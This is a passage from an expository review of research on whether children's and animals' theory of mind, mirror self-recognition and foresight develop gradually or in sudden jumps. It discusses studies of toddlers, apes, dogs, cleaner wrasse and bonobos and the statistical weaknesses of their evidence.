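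Researchers could learn more from monthly records that kept the order of the answers. Suppose a child passes about half of 21 trials. If each answer is independent of the last, about 10 of the 20 neighbouring pairs will match. If she has two ways of answering and keeps the same one 90% of the time from one trial to the next, about 18 will match. Researchers could use this difference in a hidden Markov model to distinguish a half-formed understanding from switching between two complete ones. This would be harder in practice, because children make occasional mistakes and may switch during the weeks between sessions.

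Els Blijd-Hoogewys and Paul van Geert looked for irregular growth in theory of mind more broadly. In their study, *Non-linearities in Theory-of-Mind Development*, Dutch children's average scores levelled off before age five and dipped at around six. They report that no earlier study had explicitly looked for such changes.

The dip probably isn't due to chance. The researchers simulated data in which average scores never fell with age, and a dip of similar size appeared in only about 1% to 5% of cases. The dip remained when they left out each tester's results in turn, and it appeared in all five parts of the test. It was clear in boys, but the girls' smaller dip could easily have been chance. Blijd-Hoogewys and van Geert suggest that at about six, children may begin to reason about minds more deliberately, which temporarily interferes with their earlier, more intuitive approach. They also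 mention changes in attention and inhibition as possible explanations.

They also interpret a change in the distribution of scores as evidence of a transition. When scores were growing fastest, the distribution tended to shift from a few children being ahead of the rest to a few being behind. This matches their model of growth in steps, but it would also happen if every child improved gradually and some started earlier than others. At first only the early starters would have high scores, and later only the late starters would have low ones.

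The growth model they fitted has the same problem. It belongs to a family of equations that van Geert had long used to describe skills that help or compete with one another. Van der Maas and Molenaar had already shown in 1992 that his basic equations can produce rapid accelerations but not catastrophes, which are jumps between stable states. A plateau or a dip can therefore appear without such a jump.

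Each child took the test only once, so the average could have dipped because many children got a little worse, a few got much worse, or the six-year-olds differed from the others in some way. Only 57 of the 324 children were six. Kindergarten children took the test at home and older children took it at school, so the change of setting around that age might also have contributed. The paper cites studies that followed children over time, including autistic children whose dip came later, but even a dip in every child would not be evidence of a jump.

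A proper hysteresis test of false belief would need a condition that researchers can change in small steps. They could start with the object hidden in its real location, gradually make it more visible, and then gradually hide it again. A child near the transition might begin to fail at one level of visibility and recover only at a lower one. Researchers would also need a control series to check for the effects of repetition, and they would have to retest the same children over several months. A jump would be much more plausible than it is now if the two switching points were far apart during the transition and the child had no stable period of half-right answers.

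## Is self-recognition in a mirror all or nothing?

The chimpanzees in Gallup's first experiment touched the dye on their faces once they could see it in a mirror. *Spontaneous expression of mirror self-recognition in monkeys* (Liu, Liu and Huang, 2017) describes how they also made exaggerated faces at their reflections and inspected parts of their bodies that they couldn't otherwise see. The monkeys that Gallup tested did neither. Gallup came to believe that only humans and some great apes can form a concept of themselves, according to Edison's *The Development of Visual Self-Recognition in Infancy*.

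Early studies of infants also seemed to show a sharp divide by age. Edison summarises three of them, including Amsterdam's *Mirror self‐image reactions before age two* (1972) and a 1979 book by Michael Lewis and Jeanne Brooks-Gunn. In these studies, no child under 15 months touched the mark, at most half did between 15 and 18 months, and about three quarters did between 18 and 24 months. Lewis and Brooks-Gunn thought that self-recognition changed dramatically in the second half of the second year. The rate was lower in *Mirror-image responses and the development of self-recognition*, where 52% of the infants aged 19 to 24 months recognised themselves.

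A pass on the mark test is much easier to interpret than a failure, because infants rarely seem to pass by accident. Edison cites a study in which no infant touched its face at the mirror when there was no mark. Some infants have wiped their own noses after seeing a mark on their mother, which suggests they were checking whether they had one too. But infants seldom touched their own noses when another researcher showed them a marked child on television.

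### Does each child switch or waver?

Courage, Edison and Howe (2004), in *Variability in the early development of visual self-recognition*, tested ten toddlers every two weeks between 15 and 23 months of age, and a larger group of the same ages once each. Self-recognition seemed to improve abruptly with age in the larger group, but in the ten toddlers tested repeatedly it emerged gradually and varied widely before it became stable.

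Edison's thesis gives more detail on what appears to be the same study. The larger group had 90 children, ten at each month of age. The mark was blue face paint, and a child passed by touching or mentioning it within 90 seconds of seeing the mirror. On average, the ten toddlers first passed at 17.1 months but didn't pass three times in a row until 19.1 months. One boy passed at 15.5 months, stared at his reflection or looked embarrassed at the visits from 16.5 to 18.5 months, and passed reliably only from 19 months. Several children touched the paint at one visit and behaved at the next as if they had never seen the test.

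The two-month gap probably overstates how much children waver, because even a child who never failed after first passing would need a month to pass three fortnightly tests in a row.

The abrupt rise in the larger group is puzzling if individual children changed gradually. Averaging can hide jumps, as with false belief, but it can't create them. The monthly change in a group's true pass rate is the average of the changes in each child's chance of passing, so it can't exceed the largest of those changes. The most likely explanation is that the groups were too small. Edison also asked children to find their own photograph among three, and two of ten passed at 21 months and seven of ten at 22 months. Even if the two groups were equally able, a difference at least this large would occur about 7% of the time by chance. This was also the largest of several monthly steps, which makes chance a more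 plausible explanation.

The thesis describes the rises in self-recognition, at 17 months for the mirror and 22 months for the photograph, as sudden spurts. Courage and her colleagues later argued that testing each child only once had hidden gradual change. Their conclusion is more convincing because they followed individual children over time.

A child who stops touching the paint may still recognise herself. After months of visits, Edison became convinced that many of the toddlers who only stared recognised themselves. In the larger group, 60% of the 18-month-olds touched or mentioned the paint, but 90% would have passed if staring had also counted. Repeated testing could also cause some failures, because a toddler who has found paint on his nose at the last three visits may lose interest in it.

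Jens Asendorpf and his colleagues reduced this problem by first asking children to wipe a mark off a doll's nose. Edison reports that this cut ambiguous responses by more than half and lowered the typical age of passing from 18 months to 17. The doll task probably taught the children what to do about a dirty nose without making them more self-aware.

### Two children out of 82

Broesch and colleagues later repeated Amsterdam's test in several countries. Most Canadian and American children touched the mark, but far fewer did in rural communities outside the West. In Kenya, only two of 82 children passed or showed any interest in the mark, according to *Investigating Behavioral Responses to Mirrors and the Mark Test*.

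Suppose that a share *r* of children recognise themselves and that a share *m* of those children react to the mark. If nobody passes by accident, then

pass rate = *r* × *m*

Two of the 82 children passed, or 2.4%. This could mean that only 2.4% recognised themselves and all of those reacted, or that all 82 recognised themselves and only 2.4% reacted. The pass rate is a minimum for the share of children who recognise themselves, and the real share may be far higher. Asendorpf's doll seems to have increased the share of self-recognising children who reacted (*m*) without changing the share who recognised themselves (*r*).

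The evidence is mixed for the obvious explanation of the Kenyan result, which is lack of experience with mirrors. Edison describes a study of children who lived in tents in rural Israel without mirrors. They recognised themselves at about the same age as city children, although fewer could use a mirror to find an object. Gallup and Daniel Povinelli objected that the children in tents might have seen their reflections in hubcaps and car bumpers. In Edison's own study, children with more exposure to mirrors at home were no more likely to pass.

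Children might also leave the mark alone because they don't mind it, or because they are wary of touching it in front of an adult they don't know. Even adults can freeze in front of a mirror. *Five levels of self-awareness as they unfold early in life* (Rochat, 2003) recounts an anthropologist's visit to the Biami, an isolated people in Papua New Guinea who had probably never seen a clear reflection. When they first saw themselves in a mirror, they covered their mouths, ducked their heads and stood transfixed. They might well have failed a mark test then, but that would not have shown that they had no idea of themselves.

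None of this shows that children everywhere recognise themselves at the same age. The Kenyan children may really have been slower, but too few of them responded to the test to tell by how much.

### What comes before and after the mark test

Rochat places the mark test in the middle of a longer development. He describes five levels of self-awareness, plus a level 0 at which an individual takes the reflection for part of the surroundings or for another animal:

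| Level | What the child can do | Approximate age |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Differentiation | Tell her own body from other things | Birth |
| 2. Situation | Sense where her body is in relation to other things | 2 months |
| 3. Identification | Recognise that the reflection is herself, and touch the mark | 18 months |
| 4. Permanence | Recognise herself in past images as the same person | 3 years |
| 5. Self-consciousness | Consider how she appears to other people | 4 to 5 years |

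The evidence for the early levels comes from touch and reaching rather than mirrors. Newborns tend to turn towards a touch on the cheek. Rochat and a colleague found that day-old babies did this more when an experimenter touched them than when their own hand did. By four to six months, whether infants reach for a toy depends on how far away it is and how well they can sit without falling over.

Infants can also tell their own face from another baby's before they seem to know it is theirs. Bahrick, Moss and Fadil (1996), in *Development of visual self recognition in infancy*, studied infants' reactions to recordings of themselves and other babies. Rochat reports that by five or six months, infants looked longer at another baby than at themselves, but he doesn't think they recognized themselves. They may have seen their own face often enough in mirrors to find it less interesting.

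The main evidence for level 4 comes from Povinelli and his colleagues. They secretly put a large sticker on a child's head, then showed her a video of herself. Children of three and younger tended to reach for the sticker when the video was live, but not when it was a recording made three minutes earlier. One three-year-old called the girl on the screen Jennifer, her own name, but then asked why the girl was wearing "my shirt". According to Edison, a 1996 study by Povinelli and his colleagues found a dramatic improvement between children aged 35 to 40 months and those aged 41 to 46 months.

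A three-minute delay therefore seems to postpone success from the middle of the second year to well into the fourth. But some children in Edison's study could point to their own photograph before they were two, and a photograph isn't live either. The sticker test requires more, because the child has to realise that the recording shows her as she was a few minutes ago and then infer that the sticker is still on her head.

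Rochat's levels give good reason to doubt that a child goes from no self-awareness to full self-awareness when she first touches the mark. They don't establish that self-awareness grows gradually, because, like the ordered tasks for theory of mind, they could be points in a gradual change or a series of sudden steps. Rochat also thinks that adults keep moving between the levels, for instance when someone is startled by their own reflection because they briefly mistake it for a stranger.

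Edison's results also suggest that self-knowledge has several parts. For 86% of the 90 children, the results fitted a single order: recognising themselves in the mirror, then using words such as "me" and "mine", then finding their photograph. Understanding how mirrors work didn't fit into this order. When the experimenter lowered a toy behind the children, where they could see it only in the mirror, 24% passed the mark test but failed to turn round and find the toy, while 12% found the toy but failed the mark test.

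### Practice with touch

In 2024, Chinn and colleagues published evidence that experience can lead toddlers to recognise themselves earlier. Texas Scientist's *Playing with a Purpose* describes how the researchers placed small vibrating discs on the foreheads and cheeks of toddlers aged about 14 months. The toddlers reached for the discs, first without a mirror and then in front of one. Those who touched their faces more began to recognise themselves about two months earlier.

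University of Texas at Austin's *First Recognition of Self in the Mirror Is Spurred by Touch* instead describes a comparison between babies the researchers prompted to touch their faces and babies they didn't prompt. If only the prompted babies improved, the practice probably helped. But if the researchers compared babies who happened to touch their faces a lot with babies who didn't, the first group might have been more advanced or attentive to begin with.

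The practice also closely resembled the test. A toddler who feels a disc on her cheek, sees it in the mirror and reaches for it is learning the connection that the mark test requires, so she may have learned to use a mirror without gaining any new idea of herself. The result still counts against the theory that self-recognition appears automatically when the brain reaches a certain age. It doesn't settle whether the change is abrupt, because practice could speed up a gradual change or trigger a sudden one earlier.

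Edison also concluded that practice had helped the ten toddlers, but on weaker evidence. The thesis compared the average age at which these toddlers began to pass with the age at which 75% of the other children passed. The average would be lower even if practice had no effect.

### Monkeys that learned to use a mirror

In an experiment that Liu and colleagues comment on, Chang and colleagues also used touch and vision to train rhesus monkeys to match what they saw in a mirror with where they felt their own bodies to be. The monkeys then spontaneously began to show signs of self-recognition. *Neural Evidence of Mirror Self-Recognition in the Secondary Somatosensory Cortex of Macaque* takes such results to mean that macaques, which include rhesus monkeys, have at least part of what self-awareness requires. It adds that researchers disagree about whether recognition acquired through training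 shows the same level of self-awareness as recognition that appears without it.

Some monkeys have responded without this training. Rajala, Reininger and colleagues (2010), in *Rhesus Monkeys (Macaca mulatta) Do Recognize Themselves in the Mirror*, studied monkeys with head implants for recording brain activity. In front of a mirror, they consistently directed behaviour at their own bodies and soon stopped treating the reflection as another monkey. An implant is much more noticeable than a spot of dye, so it may have given them more reason to look.

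But making the mark more interesting doesn't always work. *Which Primates Recognize Themselves in Mirrors?* describes an experiment in which researchers marked marmosets, small South American monkeys, with chocolate paste. The marmosets still didn't use the mirror to investigate the mark.

### A fish that scrapes its throat

The most surprising claim concerns the cleaner wrasse, a small fish that eats parasites off the skin of larger fish. Masanori Kohda and his colleagues published their first mark test with it in 2019. *If a fish can pass the mark test, what are the implications* explains that they chose the species because it notices odd-coloured spots on skin and is motivated to act on them. Wrasse also bite the parasites they see on other fish, so a wrasse that mistook its reflection for another fish should bite the mirror. The researchers instead looked for fish that scraped their own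 throats. *Dimensions of Animal Consciousness* reports that fish with a coloured mark did this much more than fish with a transparent one.

The primatologist Frans de Waal (2019) objects, in *Fish, mirrors, and a gradualist perspective on self-awareness*, that the fish's behaviour was ambiguous and that the marks irritated their skin. A fish might scrape an itchy throat without recognising itself in the mirror.

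In *Further evidence for the capacity of mirror self-recognition in cleaner fish*, Kohda, Sogawa and colleagues (2022) responded by testing 14 new fish. All 14 scraped their throats when they had a brown mark, but only if there was a mirror. Irritation alone would have made them scrape without a mirror, but it may still have helped. A fish that can feel something on its throat and see it in a mirror gets the same two clues as a toddler with a vibrating disc on her cheek.

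In *Cleaner fish recognize self in a mirror via self-face recognition like humans* (2023), Kohda, Bshary and colleagues showed fish photographs of themselves and of strangers. Fish that had never seen a mirror often attacked both. After passing the mark test, they became less aggressive towards their own picture and towards a picture of their own face on a stranger's body, but they still attacked a picture of a stranger's face on their own body. The researchers concluded that each fish had a mental image of its own face.

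Morin (2023), in *Self-awareness in fish?*, replies that the experiment doesn't show that the fish formed such an image, and that even if they did, it would be only a tiny part of self-awareness. The finding that the six-month-olds looked longer at other babies suggests a simpler explanation. After days with a mirror, a wrasse may treat its own face as a familiar one that poses no threat, without knowing whose it is. That could explain the reduced aggression, but it doesn't explain the throat-scraping.

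### Gallup's divide and de Waal's slope

*Rapid self-recognition ability in the cleaner fish* (Sogawa, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Big Bang" hypothesis that true self-awareness evolved only once, in the common ancestor of the great apes. Gallup's view is similar. De Waal argues that complex abilities evolve in small steps from simpler traits that many species share, so we shouldn't expect related species to differ in an all-or-nothing way. He thinks the mirror test has encouraged people to see self-awareness as all or nothing, because it sorts species into those that pass and those that fail.

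Gallup's best evidence is how differently apes and monkeys respond to mirrors. Some chimpanzees begin to examine themselves without training, but macaques have failed to recognise themselves after thousands of hours with mirrors, according to Edison. If monkeys had a weaker version of the same ability, you would expect at least a few of them to recognise themselves after so much exposure. De Waal's point about evolution doesn't rule out a divide either, because small changes in the brain over many generations might cause an abrupt change in behaviour, as in the cusp model.

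De Waal's best evidence is that many animals fit neither category. Capuchin monkeys show no clear signs of self-recognition, but they distinguish a live video of themselves from one delayed by a second. Animals that do recognise themselves also tend to reach that point gradually. *Precocious development of self-awareness in dolphins* reports that these animals usually begin by exploring the mirror or treating the reflection as another animal. They then make odd, repetitive movements, as if to check whether the reflection copies them, and only later use the mirror to look at themselves.

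Results can be just as mixed within a species. Mildener, Buchman and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence for mirror self-recognition in beluga whales (Delphinapterus leucas)*, tested four aquarium whales. Two of them, a mother and her offspring, directed many behaviours at themselves in front of the mirror. The mother passed one of the first mark tests in a series, so a single pass or fail for the whole species would be misleading.

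These cases make a strict division of species hard to defend, but they don't prove that self-recognition comes in degrees. Noticing that an image moves when you do could be a separate skill that self-recognition requires, rather than a weak form of it. If the wrasse results hold up, Gallup would have to explain a self-aware fish, and de Waal, who argues for gradual steps, would have to explain why a fish passes when most monkeys don't. In 2019, though, de Waal judged that wrasse understand mirrors at about the level of monkeys. Kohda, Sogawa and Bshary (2025), in *On the mirror test and the evolutionary origin of self-awareness in vertebrates*, suggest that many species that failed can recognise themselves, and that the tests missed it.

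With good controls, passing the mirror test shows that an individual could connect the reflection with its own body on that occasion. Failing shows much less, and neither result shows how close the individual came to the other one. To measure that, researchers need a test they can make harder in small steps, such as one that uses delayed video. *Investigating self-recognition in bonobos* describes an experiment in which five chimpanzees saw themselves live, after a delay of one to four seconds, or in footage a week old. The three that recognised themselves in mirrors were better than the other two at removing stickers from their heads when the video was live or slightly delayed.

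Researchers could test the same children every month with delays ranging from one second to several days. If the longest delay a child could manage grew steadily, this part of her self-recognition would be developing gradually, even though a pass-or-fail test at any single delay would make the change look abrupt. If she went from failing at every delay to passing at all of them within a few weeks, an abrupt change would be more plausible.

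## How much do apes and other animals grasp of what others know and believe?

In 1978 David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether the chimpanzee has a theory of mind. Researchers can't ask a chimpanzee where Maxi will look for his chocolate, so they have to infer the answer from what the animal does, which leaves room for simpler explanations. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in reply that a good test must be new to the animal, because otherwise it may just repeat whatever earned it food before (Tauzin 2025, *Communicative mentalization is limited in nonhuman great apes*).

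Researchers have since asked separately whether animals keep track of what others see, what they know, and what they wrongly believe.

### What others can see

Brian Hare, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello studied chimpanzees competing for food. A subordinate chimpanzee does best by going for food that a dominant one doesn't know about. *Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task* (Buttelmann, Buttelmann and colleagues, 2017) reports that subordinates in such studies tended to go for food that the dominant couldn't see or hadn't seen anyone hide.

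Daniel Povinelli and others object that rules about behaviour could produce the same choices. A subordinate may have learned that dominant animals take food when nothing stands between the food and their eyes. It could then predict what a dominant will do without understanding that the dominant sees the food. The objection is hard to answer, because an animal can infer a state of mind only from what it observes, and a rule can always link those observations directly to behaviour.

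In 1998 the psychologist Cecilia Heyes proposed the goggles test as a way round this. As Lonardo, Putnik and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers*, an animal tries two pairs of goggles that differ visibly only in colour and finds that it can see through only one pair. It then watches someone else put on a pair. Because it has never seen how anyone behaves in these goggles, it can only use its own experience to work out whether the wearer can see.

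Chimpanzees have had mixed results on versions of this test. They were no more likely to follow a person's gaze when the person wore a see-through mask than when the person wore an opaque one. But when they could steal food from a person, they preferred the box whose lid they knew to be opaque from that person's side.

Lonardo and colleagues tested 92 pet dogs with two tunnels, one containing a see-through screen and the other an opaque one. During the test, the dogs could see the tunnels but not the screens inside. In the first experiment, 23 of 32 dogs went first to the tunnel with the see-through screen when they wanted to watch an experimenter who was out of sight, so most remembered which tunnel held which screen. Yet they were no more likely to follow her gaze when she looked through the see-through screen than when she faced the opaque one. In the second experiment, dogs that could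 steal a forbidden treat didn't prefer the place that the opaque screen hid from her.

Other studies have found that dogs respond to whether a person's eyes are open and whether a visible barrier blocks her view. Dogs may therefore depend on cues they can see, rather than using their own experience to work out what someone else sees.

### Do bonobos notice when a partner doesn't know?

Alia Martin and Laurie Santos argued in 2016 that primates may track only what they call awareness relations. On this account, a chimpanzee registers that a rival is aware of food and expects the rival to go for it. If the rival isn't aware of the food, the chimpanzee registers nothing and has no particular expectation. This is enough to explain why a subordinate chimpanzee avoids food that a dominant one knows about, even if the subordinate has no concept of ignorance or false belief.

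*Bonobos point more for ignorant than knowledgeable social partners* (Townrow and Krupenye, 2025) tested three male bonobos. Each bonobo watched an experimenter put food under one of three cups while a human partner sat opposite. In practice trials, the partner watched too and then revealed the food, so the bonobo had little reason to point. In test trials, the experimenter hid the food while a barrier, either opaque or with a window, stood between the partner and the cups. The experimenter then removed the barrier, and the partner spent ten seconds looking over the cups and asking where the food was.

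Each bonobo had 24 trials with an ignorant partner and 24 with a knowledgeable one. The odds that a bonobo pointed were about 3.4 times as high when the partner was ignorant. For example, a bonobo that pointed on 50% of trials with a knowledgeable partner would point on about 77% with an ignorant one. The bonobos also pointed sooner when the partner was ignorant. One of them, Nyota, pointed more for an ignorant partner than when nobody sat opposite, so he wasn't merely reaching for the food.

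The study tested only three animals, and Catherine Crockford, who wasn't involved in it, told Michigan Public (2025) that at least two of them communicated more with an ignorant partner. Crockford and her colleagues had earlier found that wild chimpanzees give more warning calls about a nearby snake when other group members don't know about it. Townrow and Krupenye think those chimpanzees might just have been more agitated, or have reacted to how the others behaved.

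The bonobo results drew two objections within months. Royka and Santos (2025), in *Informing does not require attributing ignorance*, compare the bonobo to a prisoner chained in a dungeon, with the key lying outside the window. If a stranger walks past, the prisoner will bang on the window and point at the key without knowing what the stranger knows. A bonobo could likewise point because it has no idea what its partner will do. To show that bonobos understand ignorance, researchers would need to find that bonobos expect an ignorant person to behave in a specific way. For example, bonobos might be surprised if an ignorant person found food on her first try among 50 hiding places.

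Tauzin objects that the practice trials taught the bonobos that they didn't need to point when the partner had seen the food. When the partner hadn't seen it, they would get food only a third of the time if they didn't point and the partner had to guess. They could therefore learn when to point without thinking about what the partner knew. The test trials with a knowledgeable partner did differ from practice, because all test trials added a barrier and a longer wait. But Tauzin and colleagues had earlier tested a larger group of apes without this kind of practice. Those apes adjusted how they pointed, but not to give an ignorant partner better information.

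In their *Reply to Royka and Santos* (2025), Townrow and Krupenye agree that their experiment alone can't rule out the dungeon explanation. They still prefer their own, partly because other experiments suggest that apes can track false beliefs. Their case that apes can track others' ignorance therefore depends partly on evidence about false beliefs that is itself disputed.

### From failing to passing false-belief tests

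For years, apes gave no reliable sign of understanding false beliefs. Sauciuc and Persson (2023), in *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature*, describe an early test in which a person used a wooden block to mark which of two containers held food. If someone then moved the food to the other container without her seeing, the ape had to ignore her mark to find it. Apes failed this version but passed when she had seen the move. In another study with the same design, chimpanzees did the reverse, passing when the person was mistaken and failing when she was right. Kaminski, Call and Tomasello summed up their results in the title of a 2008 paper, *Chimpanzees know what others know, but not what they believe*.

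Later researchers borrowed easier tests from the study of infants. In *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs*, Krupenye, Kano and colleagues (2016) tracked the eyes of 41 chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans as they watched videos. The apes could sip juice no matter where they looked, so they didn't have to resist the temptation of food.

In one video, a person in a King Kong costume hides in one of two haystacks while a man watches. King Kong leaves while the man is away, and the man comes back with a stick to hit him. In the other, King Kong hides the man's stone under one of two boxes, then removes it while the man is away. At the end of each video, the man walks or reaches towards a point midway between the two hiding places. Twelve human adults who saw only this part couldn't tell from his movements which side he would choose.

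In the stone video, 22 of 30 apes looked at one of the boxes, and 17 of those looked first at the box where the man would wrongly expect the stone. If they had looked at random, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time. The haystack results were weaker, with only a trend in the right direction at the first showing. When the researchers showed the same apes the videos again, 19 looked first at the expected haystack and 12 at the other, a difference that could easily be chance. The two showings together gave a statistically significant result. When the researchers swapped the roles of King Kong and the man, 28 of the 41 apes looked at neither hiding place, probably because they kept watching King Kong.

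Heyes suggested that seeing the man's bright green shirt again might remind an ape of the box that held the stone when the shirt was last on screen, without the ape thinking about the man. Krupenye, Kano and colleagues (2017) checked this in *A test of the submentalizing hypothesis* by replacing the man with a green semicircle and King Kong with a grey triangle. Of 43 apes, only 22 looked at either box, and 14 of those looked first at the one that Heyes's explanation predicts.

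The researchers found no significant preference and concluded that such cues can't explain the original result. But 14 out of 22 isn't very different from 17 out of 22. If the two videos had the same effect, a gap at least this large would occur about half the time by chance. The apes may also have looked less because moving shapes are dull. The control experiment is therefore only weak evidence against Heyes's explanation.

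Buttelmann and colleagues adapted the helping task that toddlers had passed, and gave the apes a grape whatever they did. The apes first learned to unlock two boxes. In the test, an assistant moved a man's object from the first box to the second and locked both, either while the man was away or while he watched. The man then tried to open the empty first box and failed. If he hadn't seen the move, he presumably wanted the object, so the ape should unlock the second box. If he had seen it, he presumably wanted the first box open for some other reason.

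When the man was mistaken about where the object was, 17 apes chose the box containing it in 76.5% of trials. When he had watched the object being moved, 17 other apes chose that box in 53.1% of trials. The second group should have preferred the empty box but chose more or less at random. Buttelmann and colleagues suggest that these apes couldn't see why anyone would want to open an empty box, and note that 16-month-old infants had done the same.

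The apes could also have passed by assuming that anyone who doesn't know where his object is must be looking for it. A second experiment with 29 of the apes tested this. The man either saw the object go into the first box or last saw it in the assistant's hands, and he was again away when it reached its final place. The apes chose the box with the object in 72.0% of trials when he had a false belief, but in only about 50% when he was merely ignorant. This counts against the idea that they track only knowledge, since he didn't know where the object was in either case.

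### An opaque barrier and a see-through one

The apes in all these experiments could still have followed the rule that people look for things where they last saw them. To test whether they did, Kano, Krupenye and colleagues (2019) combined the video test with Heyes's goggles test in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent’s action*.

The 47 apes first watched practice videos in which King Kong hid an object in one of two boxes and a man found it. An experimenter then brought in a real barrier, a frame covered in white cloth. For 24 apes the cloth was a mesh they could see through up close, and for the other 23 it was opaque. From a distance the two looked the same. For about five minutes the experimenter held up objects and food beside the barrier and then behind it, so each ape could learn whether the barrier blocked its view.

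After a short reminder on the day of the test, every ape watched the same video. In it, a man sees King Kong hide an object in one of two boxes. The man then goes behind the barrier, with only his legs showing, while King Kong moves the object to the other box and then takes it away. The man comes out and reaches between the boxes for six seconds. An ape that has learned that the barrier is opaque should expect him to search the first box. If the ape has instead learned that the barrier is see-through, it should realise that the man saw the object being taken away, and so should not expect him to search either box in particular.

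The researchers scored each ape's looking as

(*T* − *D*) / (*T* + *D*)

where *T* is the time it looked at the first box and *D* the time it looked at the other. A score of 1 means that it looked only at the first box, and 0 means no preference. Thirty apes looked at a box at all. Those that knew the barrier as opaque had significantly higher scores than those that knew it as see-through (*p* = 0.033), and only the first group showed a reliable preference. Among the 11 apes in that group that hadn't already seen this version of the story in 2016, the average score was 0.52, meaning that they spent 76% of their looking time on the first box.

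The apes' first looks did not differ reliably between the groups. Seven of 13 apes in the opaque group and six of 17 in the other group looked at the first box first. The researchers also changed their design partway through, dropping a black barrier because it frightened one chimpanzee and its transparent version was harder to see through. These were good reasons, but having two measures and a changed design makes the *p*-value of 0.033 less convincing.

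If the finding holds, it rules out the simple rule, because both groups saw the man do the same things. It is also better evidence against Heyes than the moving shapes are, since the green shirt appeared in the same way for everyone. But the apes could still be using a more complicated rule. An ape might learn only that the barrier blocks a line between eyes and objects, then expect people to search where they last had a clear line. Kano and colleagues cite an experiment with chimpanzees and mirrors as evidence against this. They also accept that apes may have only something like Apperly and Butterfill's early system, which tracks where someone last encountered an object. To find out whether apes understand more than that, researchers would have to test whether they can predict what someone will do when he is wrong about what an object is, rather than where it is.

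The experiments bear on the three explanations roughly as follows:

| Experiment | People look where they last saw something | Attention cues | Apes track only knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| King Kong videos, 2016 | Fits | Fits | Counts against |
| Moving shapes, 2017 | No bearing | Counts weakly against | No bearing |
| Helping with a locked box, 2017 | Fits | Counts against | Counts against |
| Opaque or see-through barrier, 2019 | Counts against the simple rule | Counts against | Counts against |
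| Bonobos pointing, 2025 | A similar rule fits | Not tested | Disputed |

The helping task is evidence against explaining the apes' behavior by attention cues, because a reminder of where the object used to be should have drawn them to the empty box.

These experiments are not fully independent, so together they provide weaker evidence than separate studies would. Twenty of the 34 apes in the helping task also took part in the 2016 study, as did most of the apes in the barrier study, and the research teams overlapped. Two of the three positive results also depend on anticipatory looking, a measure whose findings in toddlers many laboratories have failed to replicate. Apes probably do more than follow the simplest rules, but it is still unclear whether they represent beliefs.

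### Separate abilities in different species

Animals seem to have some parts of theory of mind without others. Dogs respond to a person's eyes but didn't use their own experience of a screen to judge what a person could see. Santos and her colleagues concluded in 2011 that monkeys represent what others know but not what others believe. Rhesus monkeys failed a version of Onishi and Baillargeon's false-belief test. But Sauciuc and Persson cite a study in which Japanese macaques looked where a mistaken person would search.

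Ravens, which hide food and steal it from one another, passed a test much like the goggles test. Thomas Bugnyar, Stephan Reber and Cameron Buckner reported in 2016 that ravens that had used a peephole guarded their food when they heard another raven and the peephole was open, but not when it was closed. Kano and colleagues see this as consistent with their own result.

Some of the apparent gaps may come from the tests. Chimpanzees failed with masks and passed with lids, and the first experiment alone would have suggested that they lack the ability. The evidence from dogs is better than most because the researchers checked that the dogs remembered the screens. Even so, these results probably don't all reflect one ability that a species either has or lacks.

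Sauciuc and Persson think the evidence fits the view that the abilities behind human cooperation evolved gradually. Townrow and Krupenye suggest a possible sequence in which monkeys track a narrow range of mental states, apes also track ignorance and simple beliefs, and humans track more complex beliefs. They offer it as a hypothesis for future experiments to test.

Partial abilities in living species don't show that any lineage acquired its abilities gradually. Chimpanzees and macaques are relatives of humans, not ancestors, and have kept evolving since their lineages split from ours. A species may also have lost an ability that its ancestors had, or evolved a similar one independently, as ravens probably did.

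Even if the ancestors of humans went through the same sequence, the sequence would not show how quickly each step happened. The last common ancestor of humans and all other great apes lived some 13 to 18 million years ago. An ability that appeared within 100,000 years would have taken less than 1% of that time, and comparing living species couldn't distinguish it from one that developed over ten million years. Three separate abilities could also each have appeared abruptly.

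Partial forms of theory of mind count against a single jump from none to a complete one. If apes can track what others know without understanding beliefs as fully as human adults do, then at least one intermediate state can last.

None of these experiments shows how an individual ape develops. The apes in the first helping experiment were about 20 years old on average and had six test trials each. Most apes in the video studies saw one or two test videos. To learn how individual apes develop, researchers would need to test the same young apes repeatedly, as Flynn and Baker did with children.

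## When do children and animals plan for a future need?

An animal that hibernates may hoard food for a winter it has never experienced. It doesn't have to imagine the future to prepare for it, because natural selection has given it the habit. The habit can persist even when it is useless. *The evolution of foresight* (Suddendorf and Corballis, 2007) describes rats that kept storing food in parts of a maze where it was always spoiled or gone later, even though they avoided those places when they went to fetch food.

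### What a fair test must exclude

Instinct is only one of the explanations that a test of episodic foresight has to rule out. Another is simple association. An ape that often gets a grape after using a tool may come to value the tool itself. In a standard textbook model of learning, each reward moves the tool's value *V* a fraction *α* of the way towards the value of the grape. If the grape is worth 1 and the tool starts at 0, then after *n* rewards

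*V* = 1 − (1 − *α*)ⁿ

If *α* is 0.2, the tool's value reaches 0.89 after ten rewards. The ape would then pick the tool over a worthless object for much the same reason it would pick a grape, even if it couldn't use the tool until the next day.

A third possibility is that the animal is satisfying a present desire. In 1985 Norbert Bischof and Doris Bischof-Köhler suggested that animals can't anticipate a need they don't currently feel. People buy breakfast for tomorrow when they are full, but on this hypothesis an animal that isn't thirsty would never put water aside for later, except by instinct.

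Redshaw and Suddendorf (2013), in *Foresight beyond the very next event*, list four requirements for a fair test. The test should give each individual a single trial, which rules out learning from rewards. The problem should be new. The choice should take place at a different time and place from the problem, so that the individual sees no cues to the answer. The individual should succeed with more than one kind of problem.

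### Fifteen minutes in another room

The locked-box test described earlier meets these requirements. Thomas Suddendorf and two colleagues published it in 2011, along with a second problem in which a puppet wants a banana but has none. Three- and four-year-olds nearly always chose the right item when they could choose immediately. After 15 minutes in another room, only the four-year-olds did better than chance. In one experiment, 58% of them chose correctly from three items, compared with the 33% expected from guessing.

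Redshaw and Suddendorf made the future event more remote. The 24 children in their study, who had just turned four, had to choose one of six items to put in a bucket that would go back to the first room only when a five-minute sand-timer ran out. Half chose correctly, compared with the 17% expected from guessing. With no delay, 92% chose correctly.

To compare the two experiments, suppose that a share *k* of children foresee the need and choose correctly, and that the rest guess, with a chance *c* of being right. The pass rate *p* is then *k* + (1 − *k*)*c*, so

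*k* = (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

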